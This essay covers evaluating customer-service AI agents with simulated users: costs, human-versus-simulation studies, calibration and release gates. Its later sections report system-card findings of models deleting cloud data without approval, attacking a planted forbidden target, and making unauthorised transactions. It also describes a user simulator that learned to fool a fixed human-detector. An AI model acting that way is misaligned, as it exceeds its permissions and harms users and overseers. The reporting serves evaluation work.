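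Single-turn tests also qualify for batch processing, in which the provider answers many requests together at a time it chooses. OpenAI charges half price for this. Doubleword's *Model Evals* guide describes a 24-hour window for batch jobs. That is fine for 50 separate questions, but a conversation with 20 agent calls could take up to 20 days, because each call can be submitted only after the previous one finishes.

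Reasoning makes single-turn tests expensive too. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 testing more than 80 non-reasoning models. Running GPT-4o on Artificial Analysis's whole test suite, which was mostly single-turn, cost $109. Princeton's run of 115 shop conversations with GPT-4o cost $42.95.

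### Caching

Prompt caching reuses stored input when a call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, as almost every call in a conversation does. All tasks in a domain also share the same policy and tool definitions. *TraceBench* (2026) lists cached input at a tenth of the normal price for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and about a fifth for MiniMax M2.7.

Prompt caching should be the first saving because it doesn't change what the model reads. It saves the most in the banking domain when the agent gets all the documents at once, about 215,000 tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, sending them 20 times would cost $43 per conversation without caching and less than $7 with it. Caching also raises output's share of the bill (from 9% to 40% in the table's example), so lowering the reasoning effort then saves a larger share. However, lowering the effort changes the agent under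 test.

A different technique is to store the model's complete replies. Nvidia's *tau2_bench* page includes an option to do this with a cache on disk, which is useful for resuming a run that crashed. But if the second trial of a task reuses the replies from the first, the two trials are copies, and pass^k will look perfect for every task that passed once. Evaluators should give each trial its own cache or switch the option off.

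Model judges can cost more than the agent. Comparing databases costs almost nothing, but six judges that each read an 11,000-token transcript would add about $0.66 per conversation at GPT-6 Astra's input price, compared with $0.37 for the agent with caching. Judging can run in a half-price batch because the transcripts are already complete.

### Cheaper users and fewer tasks

Jain and Sandhu suggest choosing the cheapest user model that reaches a required level of fidelity. Gemma-31B costs $0.0175 per conversation and scores within two points of Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most faithful model they tested, which costs $0.0558. GPT-4.1 mini is cheaper than both but breaks its instructions more often. Over 200 conversations, replacing Gemini 3.5 Flash with GPT-4.1 mini saves about $10, which is hardly worth a less reliable test when the agent costs $78. The choice of user model saves substantially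 more at training scale, where they estimate that 64,000 conversations cost $1,100 with Gemma-31B and $3,600 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A low-fidelity user model can also make the agent look cheaper to run, because a simulated customer who reveals everything at once leaves the agent with less to do. Across seven models, the average number of agent turns rose with the user's fidelity, with a correlation of 0.955.

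Running fewer tasks can save more. Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to show which agents are better. This cut the airline set from 50 tasks to 28 and saved a median of $9.80 per run. Agent rankings on the reduced set had an average correlation of 0.944 with the full ranking, compared with 0.860 for random subsets of the same size. The worst random subset had a correlation of 0.708.

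The reduced set gives a ranking but no usable success rate, and it needs five to ten full runs before it becomes reliable. At the median of $22 per airline run, those full runs cost $110 to $220. An evaluator who has to pay for them recovers the money only after about 11 to 22 reduced runs. A large jump in agents' ability can later make the selection of tasks obsolete.

The filter will also keep tasks whose ambiguous instructions make even excellent agents fail half the time, a problem Ndzomga doesn't discuss. The filter should therefore come after the audit, especially since Ndzomga used the original airline tasks, about half of which Princeton later excluded as faulty.

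Running fewer trials saves money in direct proportion, at the price of wider error margins and less information about consistency.

### Stopping early

A message limit prevents a looping agent from running up costs, and a generous one seems to have little effect on scores. GPT-5 scored 82.5% in retail, 58.0% in airline and 93.9% in telecom when Inspect Evals ran it without a limit. The official leaderboard, which uses a limit of 100 messages, lists 81.6%, 62.5% and 95.8%. Each difference is smaller than the standard error of Inspect Evals' result. However, the ten-message limit that Inspect Evals suggests for trying out the software would cut off many ordinary conversations.

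An evaluator who needs only pass^4 from four trials can stop testing a task after its first failure, because the remaining trials can't change the result. A task that succeeds 80% of the time then takes just under three trials on average, and one that succeeds 60% of the time takes 2.2. But the share of successes among the completed trials is then a biased estimate of the success rate, because unreliable tasks get fewer trials. Using only the first trial of each task avoids this bias but gives a noisier estimate.

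Testers can also end a conversation as soon as the agent makes a forbidden change that it can't undo. This gives the right reward, but the transcript won't show whether the agent would have noticed the mistake and told the customer.

### Reusing recorded conversations

An evaluator can test a single decision, such as whether a new version of the agent still asks for confirmation before a refund, by loading a recorded conversation up to that point and asking the agent for only its next action. In the 20-call example, repeating the fifteenth call costs about $0.10 without caching, compared with $1.72 for the whole conversation, so the evaluator could sample that decision 17 times for the price of one full trial.

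A replay can confirm that a known fault is gone, but it can't measure the new version's success rate, because the earlier messages come from the old agent.

Regrading stored conversations can also save money when the grading changes. Terminal-Bench gives its tasks version numbers so that its maintainers can reuse, regrade or rerun stored trials. If a τ-bench-style answer key has the wrong refund amount, the evaluator can compare the stored final databases with the corrected key at almost no cost. But an error in the policy or the customer's instruction would have changed the conversations, so the evaluator has to pay for new ones.

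## Comparing simulated results with real people

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. In 2026, two groups of researchers had people play the customer instead, to test whether an agent scores as well with real customers. Both groups used the original tasks, including the faulty ones.

### 451 people on 165 tasks

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 people online in the United States. Three people attempted each of the 165 airline and shop tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Each participant read the customer's instruction, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2 and then filled in a survey. The team also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

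The agent passed 63.6% of its trials with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The typical gap is smaller, since 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, but the agent still succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or people than it did with real people. The team attributes the lower rates to these models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

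The transcripts suggest why simulated customers are easier to serve:

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one shop task, the customer, Daiki Johnson, wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". The participant took eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, took three and confirmed the item, the order number and a PayPal refund in a single message.

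Simulated customers also complained less than real people, who wrote things like "This is ridiculous". The models tended to suggest politely that the agent try something else. This evidence is weaker than that on length and politeness, because the team counted accusing words over all turns without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

The participants also differed somewhat from ordinary customers. A GPT-5 judge screened the conversations, and the team kept only those in which the participant had played the role and answered the survey properly. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected six of the 40 that an author had accepted. Such screening probably removes some careless or impatient people, whom a real business still has to serve. But someone acting out an instruction can forget a detail that a customer with a real parcel would remember.

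### Calibration error

Comparing two average success rates can hide large differences. Suppose people and a simulated user each have 100 conversations with the same agent:

| Tasks | Conversations | Success with simulated user | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Moderate | 40 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Easy | 20 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

The averages are 50% and 46%, which looks like good agreement. The calibration error instead adds up the gaps, ignoring their direction and weighting each by its share of the conversations:

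$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i| = 0.4 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 10 = 16 \text{ points}.$$

Here $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the success rates with people and with the simulated user at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight. (ECE stands for expected calibration error, a measure borrowed from tests of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.)

Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out, so chance alone produces an error above zero. The Carnegie Mellon team measured this chance error by comparing groups of participants with one another, and got 8.1 points. Several simulated users matched or came close to that, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 8.1 points and GPT-4o at 9.6. GPT-5.1 had an error of 17.2 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 33.9. On this measure, the best user models predict the agent's success about as well as another group of people would.

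### The User-Sim Index

The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores and ranges from 0 to 100. The first score is 100 minus the calibration error. Four others cover the customer's behaviour: style, how much they disclose, how they ask for and give clarification, and how they react to trouble. The last compares the model's survey answers about the agent with people's answers.

For each behaviour, the team compares the model's average $M$ with the human average $H$:

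$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

GPT-4o's simulated customers were polite in 49.0% of their turns and real people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of about 48. Because the comparison uses averages, a model whose customers are all mildly polite could match a population in which some people are effusive and others rude.

On the combined index, groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best user model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error but ranked 28th out of 31, with a score of 60.3. An evaluator who wants an accurate success rate would therefore choose a different user model from one who wants realistic dialogue, and the combined index is not enough to make that choice.

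Asking a model to behave more like a person didn't help much. The team told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its turns that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share containing dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 points to 29.

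### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues asked in *Lost in Simulation* whether simulated users represent some groups of people better than others. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, changing only the model that played the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

The researchers compared simulated users with people on 18 shop tasks. To choose them, they ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most of the nine groups had about 40 people, and each person attempted four tasks.

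With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50% in the simulated runs, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The simulated success rates were too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderate ones. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, which it had never solved in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs.

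Part of the first result follows from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time on average has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, and a group of tasks with no successes can only improve on a rerun, whoever plays the customer. The second result is harder to explain this way. The agent averaged about 68% across all shop tasks, so tasks it had solved 60% of the time should, if anything, have scored higher on a rerun. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because the 60% comes from only 15 simulated conversations and has a standard error of about 13 points.

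The clearest differences were between groups of Americans. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 Black participants were in that age group. Because race and dialect always went together in the sample, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

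Calibration error was also higher for the second group, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first. The first group's success rate was within a point of the simulated 50% despite that 11.7-point error, so comparing averages alone is misleading. Among people under 35, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, with no statistically significant differences between countries.

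Changing the prompt improved calibration for some groups but worsened it for others. Telling the simulated user to limit polite phrases reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a typical name and a home city improved calibration by 7.9 points for India and worsened it by 8.6 for Kenya.

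### How far the two studies agree

| | Carnegie Mellon | *Lost in Simulation* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | All 165, airline and shop | 18 from the shop, spread evenly over difficulty |
| Participants | General online workers in the US | Groups chosen by dialect, age and country |
| Instructions | As in τ-bench | Names and personality cues removed |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US) |
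| Success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 50% |

The two success rates with people aren't comparable, because GPT-4o is an older agent and the 18 tasks are deliberately harder than average. The calibration errors aren't comparable either, because the Carnegie Mellon team sorted tasks by average success across all its simulated users, which is a much steadier measure than five runs with one model.

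Despite these differences, both studies found that simulated users are at least twice as polite as people and can make an agent look better than it is. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users and people both averaged about 13 words per turn, while the Carnegie Mellon team found simulated users too wordy. Simulated users can match people's average length and still give too few two-word replies.

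The source of failures also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures with real people and 40.0% of those with simulated users, and the agent for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. A business that studies only simulated failures will therefore fix many errors in execution but may miss an agent's inability to help someone who leaves out much of their request.

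### When the customer and the grader disagree

In the Carnegie Mellon study, 180 of the 495 conversations with people received a reward of 0, but participants judged 127 of these (70.6%) to be successful. They also judged a third of the conversations that received a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

One explanation is that the answer key was wrong for some tasks, so participants who reported success on them may have been right. The Amazon audit estimated that faulty tasks limit the highest achievable score to 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. At those rates, faulty tasks would account for about 73 failures in 495 conversations. Even if participants had judged all 73 successful, more than 50 of the 127 cases would need another explanation.

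The other interpretation is that customers are poor judges of compliance. Participants don't know the policy, so someone who receives a forbidden refund has good reason to report success. The interface showed some of the agent's tool calls, but these help little without the rules. Participants can also forget to mention a condition from the instruction and leave satisfied with a result that doesn't match the key.

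The team didn't sort the 127 cases by cause, so the proportions are unknown. It found that the grader handles refusals fairly well, giving a reward of 1 to 81% of the conversations that participants marked as blocked by policy. Correct refusals may also explain some of the disagreement in the other direction, because they pass the test without giving the customer what she wanted.

Testing policy compliance therefore requires a correct answer key rather than participants' verdicts. Customers still need to be asked about the service, because participants rated the agent's efficiency, its human-likeness and their willingness to use it again almost identically whether the reward was 0 or 1. A model's ratings aren't a good substitute, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale.

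### Whether simulation gets the ranking right

There are good reasons to use simulated users even if the success rates they produce are inaccurate. The same simulated customer can be used to test every version of an agent, whereas a person who has done a task once knows what to expect. People also disagree a lot in their ratings. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of people who had used the same AI assistant to write about the same topic, and 78.5% of the pairs gave it different ratings. In that study, a conversation with a person cost $5.33 to $6.50, compared with about $0.10 for a simulated one.

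Simulated customers may inflate some agents' scores more than others, which could change the agents' ranking. For example, a customer who volunteers every detail helps an agent that forgets to ask questions more than one that would have asked anyway. Neither of the τ-bench studies shows whether this happens, because each tested people with only one agent. The Carnegie Mellon team repeated its simulated runs with a Gemini agent, and five user models kept almost the same order on the index, but that order ranks the simulated users, not the agents.

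The evidence on ranking agents comes from other kinds of task. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine AI models for maths tutoring or document writing. They had GPT-4o play the users and compared the ratings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing with a plain prompt, and 0.77 and 0.70 with a detailed profile of the user.

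These figures are respectable, but they cover 27 combinations of a model with a difficulty level or document type, so part of the agreement may come from recognising which problems are hard rather than which assistants are good. Dou and colleagues also extracted each simulated user's profile from the conversation it then re-enacted, which an evaluator without recorded conversations can't do.

Zhou and colleagues, who planted faults in simulated users, also tested whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, using nine agents that build web apps, games and documents. The simulated user from *SimulatorArena* put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users' reactions did. A simulated user running on Claude Sonnet 5 matched on 26, although its overall behaviour was the most like real users' among the six simulated users compared. The τ²-bench user prompt ranked agents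 second worst, but it was written for customer service and may not have suited these tasks.

How human a simulated user sounds is therefore only a modest guide to how well it ranks agents. *SimEval-IR* (2026), a toolkit for simulated users of search engines, reports a similar result. Most of its realism measures correlated with how well a simulated user ranked search systems at 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value. Whether a classifier could tell the simulated user from a real one was almost unrelated to how well it ranked them (0.09).

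Systems of similar quality are the hardest to rank by simulation. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked 12 search systems and agreed with the official relevance judgments at a Kendall's tau of 0.66, meaning about 83% of pairs were in the same order. Among the six systems closest in quality, agreement was 0.33 on one year's data and 0.87 on the next. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how models handle people's emotions, rankings from two simulated users agreed with a human ranking at 0.82 and 0.70, but the two models that people ranked first and second were in the middle of the simulated rankings. Simulation can probably separate a strong service agent from a weak one, but there is little support for using it to choose between two agents a few points apart.

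### Training models to be customers

Prompted models tend not to sound like customers because their developers trained them to be assistants. Several groups have instead trained models on real users' messages. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models sound natural but go off task or stop too early, whereas prompted assistants convey the request in polished, exhaustive messages.

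UserLM-2.0 starts from a small Llama model trained on the user's side of real chatbot conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for conveying the whole request, ending the conversation at the right time and writing messages that a detector classifies as human. The detector is retrained every 25 steps. With a fixed detector, the model soon learned to pass as human by writing longer messages in fewer turns, without becoming more natural.

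In this evaluation, a conversation is valid if it conveys at least 80% of the request, ends properly, avoids basic faults and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier user model, 6.7% for a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2% for real people. On requests with seven parts, UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6%, which matters for τ-bench because its instructions contain many conditions. UserLM-2.0 was also trained only on chats without tools, so its training didn't cover situations such as checking a phone or waiting for a refund.

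Models trained to simulate users have done poorly in independent comparisons so far. The four that the Carnegie Mellon team tested scored from 46.9 to 67.2 on its index, below many prompted models. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses human conversations and feedback on simulation tasks to train a user model, which then plays the customer during agent training. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a version of the MIMESIS model scored lowest overall among the six simulated users.

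Other work has narrower goals. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains user models to rate an assistant as people would, and their ratings followed the human ratings in *SimulatorArena* more closely than those of prompted models did. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a model for passing as a particular person, and a model judge rated the resulting simulator more human-like than those trained with other methods. In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of judge can change the ranking of closely matched user models, and that a model can sound realistic even when its range of vocabulary differs from people's.

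Reproducing an individual customer's choices is harder still. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a simulated twin of each person do the same. The twins mostly matched the decision to buy or not, but only about 2% chose the same product. *CUEing User Simulators* gives a more encouraging example, though it is a single case chosen as an illustration. In a τ-bench shop task, its calibrated simulated customer led the agent to make the same wrong exchange as a real participant had, while the plain simulated user got the correct item.

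### Checking a subset with people

The Carnegie Mellon team recommends comparing agents broadly in simulation and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. The procedure below builds on that advice and takes the weaknesses of the two studies into account.

1. Test at least two agents with people, ideally ones that simulation puts in a clear order. With one agent, the check can reveal a wrong success rate but not a wrong ranking.

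2. Choose audited tasks from every domain, both easy and hard. Sort them by difficulty using one set of simulated runs, then make fresh runs for the comparison, so that chance in the sorting doesn't look like a difference between people and models.

3. Recruit participants who resemble the business's customers in age, language and dialect, and assign them to agents at random. Give them the simulated user's instruction and hide the agent's tool calls. Set the rules for excluding a conversation in advance, and report results with and without the exclusions.

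4. Decide how small a gap the check has to detect. Thirty tasks with three people each and two agents make 180 conversations, or roughly $1,000 at the prices Dou and colleagues paid. With 90 conversations per agent and a success rate near 70%, the margin of error is about ten points. That is enough to notice a 14-point gap but not a five-point one.

5. Ask each participant whether the agent succeeded, with a separate answer for a request that the policy ruled out. Someone who knows the policy should then read every conversation in which the participant and the grader disagree, and record whether the key was wrong, the agent broke a rule or the participant left something out.

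6. Compare success rates for each agent, difficulty level and group of participants. Calculate the calibration error between two groups of people as well, because the simulated user can't be expected to do better than that.

7. If people and simulated users put the agents in the same order with a similar gap, keep using simulation to compare versions, and quote the human success rate when describing how customers will fare. If the simulated user helps one agent more than the other, adjust it using half of the human conversations and test it on the other half.

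8. Repeat the check when the user model changes, or when a new agent handles conversations very differently, for example by asking far fewer questions.

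## Deciding when a release should wait for the result

A full run, including reading the transcripts, takes most of a working day, so a team that releases often can't wait for one every time. The wait makes sense when a change could cause a fault that quicker tests would miss and customers would run into, but many changes carry no such risk.

### Cheap tests first

Tests that need no conversation can run on every change, because they finish in minutes and point straight at the fault.

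| When | What runs | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Program checks of the tools, single-turn tests, replays of recorded conversations | The refund tool pays the wrong card |
| Every night | 10 to 20 simulated conversations | The agent stops asking for confirmation, or gets stuck in a loop |
| Before a release that could change the agent's decisions | The full suite, with several trials per task | The agent gives in when a customer argues |
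| After the full suite | A limited trial with real customers | The agent can't cope with two-word replies |

A tool check involves no language model. For the airline, a program calls the cancellation tool on a copy of the database and confirms that only the right reservation changed. Single-turn tests and replays then check individual decisions, such as whether the agent refuses to change a basic-economy ticket when it already has all the facts.

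The nightly conversations should cover the requests that matter most. The software vendor botBrains recommends simulating high-volume topics and risky procedures that write data or move money, such as cancellations and refunds. Databox has an agent for analysing business data. It tests whether a new model, prompt or architecture has made the agent better or worse by using a small set of tasks and a simulated user that knows its goal. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to detect in a small sample. It says mature agents may need larger and harder suites.

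Reading transcripts usually costs more than the model fees, so on ordinary nights a team can read only those from tasks whose results have changed.

The limited trial comes last because it exposes customers to whatever the other tests missed. Sierra's *Simulations* says companies release traditional software to 1% of users, then 10%, 50% and finally everyone. It argues that agents need a totally different approach because the same input can produce different outputs. This variability is a good reason to simulate, but also to keep the gradual release, since a fault that affects one conversation in 500 will probably not appear in a suite of 200 conversations.

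### Which changes call for the full suite

Four kinds of change can alter the agent's decisions in almost any conversation.

- A new model. Even a better model can behave in ways the task writers didn't foresee, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with basic-economy tickets.
- A new policy. Someone also has to revise the answer keys before the run. If the airline extends its cancellation period from 24 to 48 hours, a customer who booked 30 hours ago is now entitled to a cancellation, and the old key would fail an agent that grants it.
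- A rewritten system prompt. An added line that asks for shorter replies may lead the agent to leave out the price when it asks for confirmation.
- A new or modified tool that changes records. The tool itself may work perfectly while the agent fills in a new field incorrectly.

Changes to logging, page layout or server speed don't need the full suite, nor does fixing a typo in a greeting. The nightly conversations are usually enough for a tool that only reads data, unless its output decides what a customer is entitled to, as with a tool that returns the membership level.

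A provider can change a model even when the business releases nothing, so the full suite should also run on a schedule, perhaps monthly. In a lesson on testing coding agents, Anthropic recommends running tests both on a schedule and whenever the files that steer the agent change.

### The decision rule, with an example

A release should wait if

$$q \times d \times L > C + D.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the change introduces a fault that the cheaper tests miss, $d$ is the chance that the full suite catches that fault, and $L$ is the loss if the fault reaches customers. $C$ is the cost of running the full suite, and $D$ is the cost of the delay.

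Suppose a shop's agent handles 2,000 conversations a day. A typical fault of this kind would affect 3% of them and cost $25 each time in wrong refunds and repeat calls, or $1,500 a day. If the shop needs four days to notice and go back to the old version, $L$ is $6,000. The suite catches 60% of such faults. Four trials of 50 tasks cost $100 in model fees, and reading a fifth of the transcripts costs $240. A day's delay loses the $200 that the new version should save, so the right-hand side comes to $540.

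| Change | Assumed $q$ | Expected loss avoided | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 30% | $1,080 | yes |
| Rewritten refund policy | 20% | $720 | yes |
| New read-only tool for tracking parcels | 5% | $180 | no |
| Corrected typo in the greeting | 0.5% | $18 | no |

The break-even point is a 15% chance of a hidden fault. With ten times as many customers, the loss and the value of a day's savings both grow tenfold, and the break-even point falls to 6.5%. All the values of $q$ here are guesses. A team that records which releases caused trouble can replace the guesses with its own figures after a year or so.

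The rule also covers urgent repairs. If the version in use is losing $1,500 a day and the shop can't go back to an older one, waiting a day for the fix costs $1,500 instead of $200. This raises the break-even point to 51%, so the team should release the fix after the cheap tests and run the full suite later.

Deciding whether to build the suite at all requires a different calculation. Each model change saves $540 net, so the shop would need about 17 changes to recover the $9,000 assumed earlier for writing and auditing 50 tasks. For a business of this size, the suite is worth the money only if it also helps in other ways, for example by preventing one very expensive breach or by letting the team adopt new models sooner. Anthropic considers the second benefit easy to overlook, and reports that teams without such tests spend weeks on each new model. In *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*,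 Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026), two engineers at the video-editing software company Descript, report that with their tests they get results on quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours per model change.

### Setting the gate

A release gate needs a minimum score, a maximum drop from the current version, and a list of breaches that stop a release whatever the score. The team has to write down all three before the run.

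The minimum score prevents slow decline. If the only rule is that a new version may lose at most three points, five releases in a row can each lose two, leaving the agent ten points worse without failing the gate. The limit on drops is still necessary, because an agent that falls from 97% to 88% has a serious fault even if the minimum is 85%.

Chance affects both thresholds more than people tend to expect. Take 50 tasks with one trial each and a minimum of 85%, which means 43 passes. If every task has the same chance of success, the gate behaves like this:

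| True success rate | Chance of passing the gate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 88% |
| 85% | 52% |
| 80% | 19% |

The gate blocks one sound release in eight and lets through one in five of the versions that are ten points worse. Setting the maximum drop at five points does no better. With one trial per task, it would stop about 20% of releases that changed nothing. Four trials per task would reduce this false alarm rate to about 4%, but the gate would still miss about half of the true five-point drops, as any threshold does when it equals the drop it is meant to catch. On the 26 airline tasks that Princeton HAL considers clean, losing two tasks in a single run would exceed the five-point limit.

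The list of severe breaches can be the same short list used to fail a single trial, plus disclosure of another customer's data. If a person confirms one of these breaches in the transcript, the release waits until someone has found the cause.

If a test of 200 conversations finds no breach, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and the rates that matter may be far lower. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the model continued 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A monitor flagged 34 for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. At that rate, a sample of 200 ordinary tasks would have an 88% chance of containing no such behaviour.

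The tasks for these checks should therefore tempt the agent. A simulated customer can give the wrong postcode and plead, or ask for a refund to somebody else's card. OpenAI did this by planting an attractive but forbidden target in difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. If a breach would be intolerable, it is better to make it impossible in software. For example, if a refund tool accepts only the customer's own payment methods, there is no need to test that rule in simulation.

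### Why 50 tasks can't show a five-point fall

To compare two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with independent conversations, an evaluator needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

conversations per version. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 90% to 85%, $n$ is about 680. With 50 conversations per version the power is only about 12%. The success rate would have to drop to about 68% before a test of that size detected it 80% of the time.

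Giving both versions the same tasks helps. Let $\delta$ be the fall and $w$ the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results, with one trial each. The evaluator then needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(w - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

tasks:

| Comparison | Conversations per version |
|---|---|
| Independent conversations | 683 |
| Same tasks, results differ on 15% | 463 |
| Same tasks, results differ on 10% | 306 |
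| Same tasks, results differ on 5%, always for the worse | 149 |

The last row is the best possible case, and it still requires three times as many tasks as the suite has. Pairing helps more when the agent is more consistent, and running the old version twice gives a good estimate of its consistency. If every task succeeds 90% of the time, the two runs will disagree on 18% of tasks by chance alone, and pairing will help almost not at all.

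Repeating the 50 tasks 14 times would provide 700 conversations per version, enough to detect a fall in performance on those tasks. At $0.50 per conversation, testing both versions would cost $700. But we would learn little about requests outside the suite. Suppose the new version is as good as the old one except that it always fails on a kind of request that makes up one in 20. On average, a suite of 50 tasks includes 2.5 requests of this kind, and there is an 8% chance that it includes none, however many times each task is repeated.

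When the suite does include such a request, single-task results reveal much more than the average. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task will fail four trials in a row only once in 10,000. A task that went from four passes to four failures is therefore almost certainly a real change, even if the overall score fell by just two points. For a small suite, requiring someone to investigate every such task is more useful than setting a tight limit on the average.

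### What organisations say they do

A release gate needs a test score, a threshold, and someone who will hold the release if the score falls short. Companies publish many scores but say much less about their gates.

Anthropic's guide separates capability tests, which start with a low pass rate and show where the agent can improve, from regression tests, which contain tasks the agent already handles and should keep a pass rate near 100%. Once an agent does well on a capability test, the tasks in it can move to the regression suite. The guide recommends running automated tests on every change and model upgrade, A/B tests (which compare versions on real traffic) for significant changes, and monitoring after launch. It calls automated tests a first line of defence but doesn't name a result at which a release must stop. Anthropic's lesson on coding agents tells teams to gate configuration changes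 on the results. If a change lowers the pass rate, a person reviews it and decides whether it goes in.

Sierra comes closest to a release gate based on simulated customers. Agents on its platform should pass their simulations before anyone publishes a change to a customer-service procedure, and developers can make a release depend on chosen simulations. On its page about testing voice agents, Sierra also recommends building the tests into the release process so that broken agents don't reach production. The platform generates test cases from a company's procedures, knowledge base and past transcripts. A second AI agent judges whether the customer reached the goal and whether the agent being tested followed procedure, so a pass on Sierra's platform isn't the same as a pass in τ-bench.

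Sierra says that its customers run more than 35,000 tests a day and that this enables them to reach resolution rates of up to 90%. Sierra sells the product and gives no comparison with customers who test less, so the second claim is weak evidence that the tests work. Sierra also doesn't say how many releases the simulations have stopped.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes two tests that resemble τ-bench in different ways. In one, OpenAI uses realistic but adversarial simulated users to test conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The conversation develops in response to what the model says, and the score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies.

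The other test puts the model in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI doesn't mention a simulated user in this test, but it compares results with and without a written confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases without the policy and 7.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 6.8% and 4.3%. The policy evidently matters far less for the newer model, which OpenAI also trained to be careful with consequential actions.

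Those are scores, and OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives another, reporting 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol in difficult business scenarios. But the system card also describes a gate. Before employees could use Astra widely, the model had to go through "blocking" alignment evaluations and a period of restricted use, and OpenAI paused any work that didn't meet the new safeguards. OpenAI's description of this step doesn't include a pass mark.

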